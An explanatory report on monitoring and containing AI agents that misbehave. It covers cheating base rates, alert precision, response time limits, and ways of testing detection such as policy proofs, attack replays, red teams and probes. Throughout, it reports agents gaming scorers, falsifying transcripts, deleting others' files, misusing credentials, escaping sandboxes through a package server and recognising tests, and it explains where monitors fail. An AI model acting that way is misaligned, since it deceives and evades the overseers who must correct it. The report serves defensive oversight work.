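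These results don't show how well learned profiles would work on agents' logs, and they don't establish which method is best because the studies counted different things. Fixed rules are the best choice for the few steps that lead directly to serious harm, because the company can make those steps rare. Sequence rules are worth the extra false alarms where two common permissions are dangerous together. Learned profiles are better for ranking alerts than for paging people at night.

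All these methods can work from an agent's actions alone, but AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that monitors limited to actions miss some misconduct. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of monitors that read a model's available reasoning along with its tool calls and sequences of activity.

### Why the base rate is uncertain

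The rate of ten harmful calls in a million was an assumption, and nobody knows the real rate for agents at work. The best-known rates come from tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat to complete a task. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

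The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates for individual models are imprecise. For example, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

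A scenario can measure cheating only if it gives the agent a way to cheat. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but many workplace tasks offer no useful shortcut, and others offer one that is no easier than an honest solution. The test also gives its 25 scenarios equal weight, whereas an agent at work may do one routine task thousands of times and get a task with a useful shortcut once a month. The rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but a company can't use them as the *P*(*H*) in Axelsson's formula.

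The error could be large. Suppose the detector now judges each of the 20,000 daily runs as a whole, catches 99 percent of misbehavior and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

| Share of runs with misbehavior | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8%, the highest rate in Gray Swan's test | 12,434 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 0.8%, the lowest rate in the test | 158 | 20 | 89% |
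| 0.005%, or one run a day | about 1 | 20 | 5% |

A detector whose alerts were nearly always right in the test could have 19 out of 20 alerts turn out false in real use, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Gray Swan's measure also covers all cheating, much of which does little damage, so the rate of serious harm should be lower still.

Instructions also change how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, with an audit of all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure. These two behaviors require different alerts, and a company that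 knew only the overall rate would miss the shift between them.

OpenAI found that agents were generally more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they reasoned for longer. A rate that a company measures on short tasks may therefore be wrong once it gives the same agents longer ones.

Published rates also often use different denominators. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the same kind of benchmark, while Dreadnode found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs. Dreadnode's models succeeded in 41.5 percent of all runs but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so they succeeded by cheating in about 15 percent, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Differences in models, internet access and the thoroughness of the audits could all have contributed to the gap.

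Collections of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, including 49 of misused credentials. An AI classifier labeled 121 of the incidents as severe. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which shows that the behavior is widespread in tests but gives no rate for ordinary work.

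A company could estimate its own rate of harmful runs by having people check a random sample. But if one run in 20,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing none. The company would learn that serious misbehavior is rare, but not whether to expect it daily or yearly. It should therefore choose alerts that would be useful anywhere in that range, which again favors alerting on events that almost never occur in legitimate work.

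### OpenAI's time limits

After the July incident, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the paged teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

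The 30-minute rule for pausing reverses the burden of proof, so staff no longer need to be convinced that an agent is doing harm before they stop it. If the rule had applied to the unheeded alert of June 27, staff could not have left the agent running just because they had found out where the port sweep came from. They would have had to conclude that the sweep was harmless, though they could still have been wrong.

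Together, the limits allow up to an hour between a monitor's first flag and a pause. A pause within an hour would have come soon enough to protect the secrets that agents read after OpenAI's alert of July 19, but too late for the malicious package in Anthropic's incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 320 actions an hour on July 11. The hour also starts only when a monitor flags the activity, so it excludes any delay in collecting the records or applying the rules.

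OpenAI is still building a feature that would end evaluations automatically if the paged staff don't respond within a short time. It is also building a tool that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of workload. That could shorten the last stage, since stopping one run is little use when hundreds of similar agents are working on the same task. OpenAI also plans to specify who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return to service.

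When an alert is reliable and the harm can happen in seconds, the first response has to be automatic, like the revocation in Ghifiardi's decoy tests. People can then decide whether to restore the agent's access.

### The cost of needless stops

Stopping an agent disrupts its work even when the alert is false. An agent halted halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave some records in each place. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in ordinary computer networks, where acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but a detector that everyone ignores is useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before acting on a signal.

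A simple calculation shows when an immediate stop is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is true, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *B* the net benefit of stopping a harmful action. Stopping pays on average if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the example with 1,000 false alerts a day, *p* is about 1 percent, so the benefit of stopping a harmful call has to be roughly 100 times the cost of a needless stop. If each needless stop costs $50, the company spends $50,000 a day to stop ten harmful calls, or about $5,000 for each. That is worth the money if the calls would have released customer records, but not if they would only have misspelled a product name. When half the alerts are true, the benefit only has to exceed the cost.

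The same inequality is why the response should be as narrow as possible. Holding one payment for ten minutes is much less disruptive than shutting down every support agent, so a company can do it on weaker evidence. If the suspected harm doesn't depend on what an agent learns, the company can also let the agent keep reading but remove its permission to send or change anything. A broader shutdown makes sense when the agents share credentials or are cooperating, because stopping one would leave the others free to continue.

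Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when an agent's next steps are reversible, but it is a poor choice when the agent is one step from irreversible harm, because the evidence may not come until the harm is done. OpenAI's half hour is a compromise between these two cases. Its downside depends on how many false alerts staff can recognize in that time, a number OpenAI has not published.

Frequent needless stops also create pressure to weaken the alerts. Engineers whose work keeps stopping will ask for exceptions, and responders may become quicker to declare false positives to avoid pausing anything. A company should count these decisions and check some of them later, since a missed case is most likely to be among the alerts that staff dismissed in the first few minutes.

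### How long companies take

Most companies are slower than OpenAI's new limits. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked 202 technology and security leaders about this in the same study for Cequence that found little enforcement of least privilege. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, published by SecurityInfoWatch in August 2026, gives the main results.

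| How the organization would detect an agent's out-of-scope action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Detect and contain it automatically within minutes | 32.2% |
| Detect and contain it within hours, with manual steps | Nearly 55% |
| Find it at a scheduled review | 8% |
| Learn of it only after measurable impact | 4% |

Agents had already acted outside their intended scope at 65 percent of the organizations. Nearly 29 percent reported measurable effects, such as exposed data or disrupted work, and 36 percent had caught a near miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* also reports that seven organizations most often learned of such behavior from a customer or partner first. At those seven, the event record, the alert rule or the response had usually failed before anyone inside noticed.

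The 65 percent figure counts organizations, not actions, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave. A company with 500 agents and one incident counts the same as a company with one agent that misbehaves every day. The response times are the respondents' own estimates, and people may be optimistic about systems they manage. With 202 answers, chance could move the 32 percent figure by about six points in either direction.

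A company may detect misbehavior quickly and still have no rule for stopping it. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by The Paypers, 38 percent of organizations required human approval when an agent exceeded its defined scope, 24 percent required only a log entry, and 11 percent blocked the action automatically.

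## Testing whether harmful sequences raise alerts

A company can test whether it would contain a misbehaving agent within minutes by staging the misbehavior. For example, a tester could use the coding agent's identity to request the deployment credential, then time how long the alert takes to reach an engineer and how long the engineer takes to cut off access. Most published tests of this kind come from ordinary network security, where the intruder is a person or a script, but they exercise the same logs, alerts and responders that a company would rely on to catch an agent.

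| Kind of test | What it takes in | What it does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proof | The written access policies and a question about them | Checks all possible requests mathematically | Whether the policies ever allow a certain action |
| Attack replay | A list of steps that real intruders have used | Runs safe imitations of the steps | Which steps the current tools block, log or report |
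| Red-team exercise | A goal and permission to attack | Lets skilled people or agents find their own route | Whether tools and staff stop a complete attack |
| Alert probe | One alert rule and a harmless event that should trigger it | Triggers the event on a schedule | Whether that alert still works |

### What to measure

Suppose testers try 40 harmful sequences. Thirty-four of them raise an alert, but six of those alerts come after the harm. The testers also watch two weeks of normal work and run 500 legitimate tasks.

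| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful sequences detected before harm | Sequences with an alert before the harm, divided by all harmful sequences tried | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| Time to detection | From the first unauthorized step to the alert | Median 4 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the first unauthorized step until the agent can do no more harm | Median 35 minutes |
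| False alarms per day | Alerts on legitimate activity, divided by days of normal work | 42 in 14 days, or 3 a day |
| Legitimate tasks refused | Legitimate tasks blocked, divided by all legitimate tasks tried | 10 of 500, or 2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 85 percent detection here (34 of 40), although only 70 percent of the sequences raised an alert before the harm. The company may stop even fewer in time, because its response to an alert is not immediate.

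Detection times can also mislead because they cover only detected sequences. A company that catches two of ten attacks, each within a minute, has a short average detection time even though it missed eight attacks. The last two measures are needed because a tool that blocks everything would score perfectly on the first three.

### Proofs about a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checks access policies with a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, explains that Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and checks them with an SMT solver. SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, the abstract of a talk on the system, gives typical questions, such as whether a certain user, or someone who hasn't logged in, can access a certain resource. Zelkova handles more than a billion queries a day.

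Suppose the software company wants to prove that its coding agent can never deploy. The solver looks for a request *r* for which

Agent(*r*) and Deploy(*r*) and Allow(*r*)

are all true, meaning that the request comes from the agent, is for a deployment, and has the policies' permission. If no such request exists, the policies forbid every deployment by the agent. If one does exist, the solver can usually produce an example. Perhaps an old rule allows deployments from a range of internal network addresses, and the agent's sandbox happens to be in that range.

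Testers who tried sample requests could easily miss this, because IPv4 alone allows about 4.3 billion internet addresses. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) explains that Zelkova's results can cover all requests because it uses proofs rather than rules of thumb or pattern matching.

The same technique can compare two versions of a policy, as Progent does. A company can run this comparison before every change and have a person review any permission the new version adds.

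Proofs can establish some of the conditions that make misbehavior easy to notice. One proof might show that no policy lets the agent write to the audit log. Another might show that the policies refuse every request the agent makes to deploy, so each attempt results in a refusal that can trigger an alert. Neither proof shows that the server logs the refusal or that anyone reads the log entry.

A proof also covers only the policy, not the software that is supposed to enforce it. Surapani and colleagues list enforcement at the moment of a tool call as one of the main unsolved problems for agents. If some calls never pass through the policy gate, a proof about the gate's rules doesn't apply to them.

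A correct answer can also be too narrow. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. A proof that this agent can't read customer records would be valid, but the agent could still help another agent read them. Similarly, OpenAI could have proved that its sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but its agents would still have reached the internet through the package server.

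### Replaying known attacks

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that intruders have used. Testers imitate these techniques safely and record whether the defender's tools block, log or report them.

The largest published counts come from Picus Security, which sells software for simulating attacks. Its customers ran the simulated attacks in their own systems. Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* covers the 2025 results, and Underhill's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026) covers the 2026 results.

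| January to June | Simulated attacks | Prevented | Logged | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 160 million | 62% | 54% | 14% |
| 2026 | Over 338 million | 69% | 58% | 14% |

If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, only about a quarter of logged attacks raised one in 2026. Companies kept more records, but those records did not produce more alerts. Underhill reports that performance problems caused 49 percent of detection rule failures, up from 24 percent a year earlier, while log collection problems caused 41 percent.

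The overall prevention rate of 69 percent is too optimistic a guide to how well the same tools would restrain an agent, because an agent has authenticated access from the start and exploring systems is often part of its job. Once a simulated attacker had authenticated access, companies prevented only 37 percent of its actions, and only about 10 percent of attempts to explore systems and collect data.

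The finding that most simulated attacks raised no alert is believable, but 14 percent may be far from the alert rate at other companies, because the companies tested had chosen to buy Picus's product. Many simulations probably repeated the same techniques in the same systems, so their huge number does not make the percentages precise. Picus also benefits if companies worry about their alerts.

That rate also doesn't measure how many complete attacks would go unnoticed. Under the intruder's dilemma, an attack with ten independent steps, each with a 14 percent chance of raising an alert, would raise at least one alert about 78 percent of the time, but the steps may not be independent.

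### Perfect scores in the MITRE evaluations

MITRE also evaluates commercial security products. In the round published in December, MITRE (2025) tested products from 11 vendors against imitations of attacks by Scattered Spider, which commits crimes for money, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors. The vendors advertise their own results, and several claimed 100 percent detection, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025).

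Sophos, for example, reported that its product detected all 16 steps and 90 sub-steps. According to a footnote, this was in the "Configuration Change" run, which followed adjustments to the product. Cybereason claimed to have detected all 90 sub-steps without such adjustments and with no false positives.

*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the research firm Forrester, describes a test in which every activity was harmless, so any blocking was a mistake. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked something, according to Forrester. Cybereason claimed no false positives. It may have meant a different part of the evaluation, but a buyer who read only its announcement would not learn of the mistake. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop, in *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, that some vendors in the previous year's round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

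The number of alerts also varied widely. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, though their consoles may hide some of the less serious ones. Forrester attributes the low counts to products combining related alerts into one case, so the vendors with few alerts didn't necessarily detect less.

MITRE dropped one test because the attacker's changes to a login system were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate ones. An alert on such a change would still be useful if the agent making the change had no reason to administer logins.

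MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that the evaluations give vendors an opportunity to upgrade their products beforehand. That is good for customers, but it means that a perfect score partly measures how well a vendor prepared for those two groups. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew. Clancy conceded that MITRE doesn't always get the difficulty right.

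### Covered techniques and covered routes

Companies often summarize such results as the share of ATT&CK techniques for which they have a working alert. This share is a poor measure of how many routes to harm they would notice.

Suppose ten techniques in the catalog could work against the software company, and four routes lead to a bad deployment. Each route consists of ordinary work plus a request for the deployment credential, which is one of the ten techniques. Alerts for the other nine techniques would cover 90 percent of the techniques but none of the routes, while a single alert for the credential request would cover 10 percent of the techniques and all four routes.

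A technique also counts as covered even if its alert comes too late to prevent the harm, as an alert on the deployment itself might. The company should instead count routes to harm, and treat a route as covered only if an alert would give someone time to stop the agent first.

A list of techniques can also lead defenders to look only for what is on it. In a 2023 test of a federal agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found that detection based on "known-bad" activity made it harder to notice alternative attack methods (CISA, 2024).

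SE Labs, a British testing company, has a program called PIVOT that follows each attack from beginning to end. It distinguishes between products that only identify malicious activity, products that raise an alert but let the attacker go further, and products that interrupt the attack before significant harm. Poireault reports that the vendors taking part include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have checked the evidence.

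### Red-team exercises

A red team attacks an organization with its permission and chooses its own route to an agreed goal. In one type of exercise, CISA gives the organization's defenders no notice, imitates a foreign government's hackers over a long period, and measures how long such hackers could stay in the network. It then works with the defenders on what they missed. Red teaming is the only one of the four kinds of test that regularly includes the people who judge alerts and decide how to respond.

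In August 2026, CISA described simultaneous red team exercises at two organizations. The red team used nearly identical methods on both but got very different results, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

| | Government services organization | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | Never noticed | Isolated three computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
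| Later stages | Never noticed | Blocked an attempt to reach its control network |
| Final result | Red team controlled the network and reached cloud accounts | Red team controlled the network and reached cloud accounts |

The last row makes the utility look worse than it was. CISA says the utility responded so quickly that the red team had to switch to an "assume breach" exercise, in which testers continue as if they had already broken in so that they can examine the later defenses.

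The government organization had records of the attack, but it was also receiving thousands of false alarms, many with a higher severity than the real alerts, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). When staff reviewed some of the alerts the red team had caused, they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did, so they marked the activity as a false positive. Under the rule OpenAI adopted after the July incident, that uncertainty would have been a reason to pause the activity.

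WaterISAC, which serves the water industry, credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its defenders act quickly, rather than to a larger budget. The explanation is plausible, and CISA's account supports it. But a comparison of two organizations can't show how much each factor contributed or establish a detection rate for other organizations. Red-team exercises are slow and expensive, so a company may get only one or two results a year. They are useful for the particular failures they find, such as a real alert that staff dismissed.

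### Alert probes

An alert that worked during an exercise in March may have stopped working by June. Someone might rename a log field, move a server or change an access rule and break the alert without causing an error. The failure is easy to miss because a broken alert and a day without misbehavior both produce no alerts. Picus Security blamed weak alerting in 2025 partly on badly configured detection rules, gaps in the logs and problems connecting different systems.

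A probe tests an alert by deliberately causing a harmless event that should trigger it. A test identity with no real access might request the deployment credential once an hour, while a separate program checks that the refusal reaches the central log and that the alert reaches the paging system within five minutes. If the alert doesn't arrive, the program notifies the security team that alerting is broken.

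If the probe runs daily, a broken alert can go unnoticed for up to a day, and for half a day on average. Running it hourly reduces the average to 30 minutes. If the company has 200 alert rules, hourly probes cause 4,800 alerts a day, so a program has to check them and contact people only when an expected alert is missing. The company should still let an occasional unannounced probe page an engineer, to test whether the page wakes anyone.

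Probes are the narrowest of the four tests. A successful probe shows that one rule responded to one event at one time, but it can't reveal a route that nobody wrote a rule for.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company tries *n* harmful sequences and detects all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a detector with a small weakness will often pass a short test. If *p* is the miss rate and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

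(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is about −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no misses | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 82% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 40% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 5% |
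| 485 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.8% |

Even if all 20 harmful sequences in a test raise alerts, the true miss rate could be almost one in seven. Supporting a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a miss, and supporting one of about 0.6 percent takes 485. A single miss makes a small test much weaker. Ghifiardi's decoy caught 19 of 20 agents, an observed miss rate of 5 percent, but the corresponding upper bound is about 22 percent.

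The same calculation works for false alarms, where *n* is the number of legitimate runs. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 legitimate runs, which bounds its false-alarm rate but not its miss rate.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a company tests ten routes 30 times each and gets 300 clean results. If the detector always catches some routes and always misses others, repeating a route adds no information, so the company effectively has ten trials. The upper bound on the share of missed routes is then about 26 percent, not 1 percent. The 90 sub-steps in MITRE's evaluation came from only two scenarios, so detecting all 90 is much weaker evidence about a third attack than 90 independent trials would be.

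The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later misbehavior. An attacker doesn't choose routes at random, and neither does an agent that keeps trying after each failure. If the detector misses one route in 100 and a persistent agent keeps trying until it finds that route, the real miss rate could be far higher than 1 percent. That risk is smaller if the detector catches the failed attempts and someone stops the agent before it finds the missed route.

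### Unknown routes

All these tests are limited to the routes people know about. Testers can get a list of routes from an attack graph, but they will miss anything the graph leaves out, such as the message board on OpenAI's package server.

Red teams partly answer this objection because they can look for routes that nobody listed. AI agents could make the search much cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. The tests are meant to find weaknesses across software, supporting services and configuration, instead of checking one system at a time. OpenAI's July agents had already found a previously unknown flaw in the package server, so agents could probably find routes that staff had overlooked.

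But a search may find nothing only because it was too short or the searcher was not good enough. A company can reasonably be more confident after a capable agent has searched for a month without success, but no formula like 3/*n* gives an upper bound on the risk from routes that nobody has thought of.

### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. In Picus's surveys, the prevention rate fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025 and then returned to 69 percent, though different customers and attacks could explain some of the change. Each new tool that a company adopts can also create a route that earlier tests did not include, and new tools appear quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

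The best response is to test more often. A company can repeat policy proofs whenever someone changes a permission, run probes every hour, and replay known attacks after each software update. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work as intended. It is also working toward continuous red-teaming by agents, but its security teams were still conducting the first assessments when it announced the plan. OpenAI described both efforts as work in progress and gave no detection rates, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

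Constant testing could also make real misbehavior easier to dismiss. If red-team agents are always attacking the company's systems, responders will have a ready explanation for every strange event, as OpenAI's staff probably did for the port sweep of June 27. Each test agent therefore needs its own identity and a record of what it may attack, so that responders can quickly tell whether it is carrying out a planned test or has gone beyond it.

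### Agents that recognize a test

An agent might behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. This is a serious problem for measuring how often agents misbehave, because an agent that behaves well in a test may not do so in real work. For example, some of OpenAI's July agents tried to falsify transcripts that they expected the scorer to read.

Testers don't have to wait for the agent to misbehave to test an alert. A person or a simple script can perform the harmful sequence under the agent's identity. If an alert on requests for the deployment credential fires for the script, it should also fire for the agent, regardless of what the agent believes about its situation.

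Scripted tests work best for fixed rules about single actions. A learned profile might flag a script merely because it runs at a different speed from the agent, and the test would wrongly count that as detecting the harmful sequence. A script also follows a route that its author chose, whereas a real agent might choose another. Agents that search for new routes can help, but one that recognizes the exercise might not search as hard as it would for a real task. If it finds few routes, the company can't tell whether few exist, which is a good reason to keep human testers involved.
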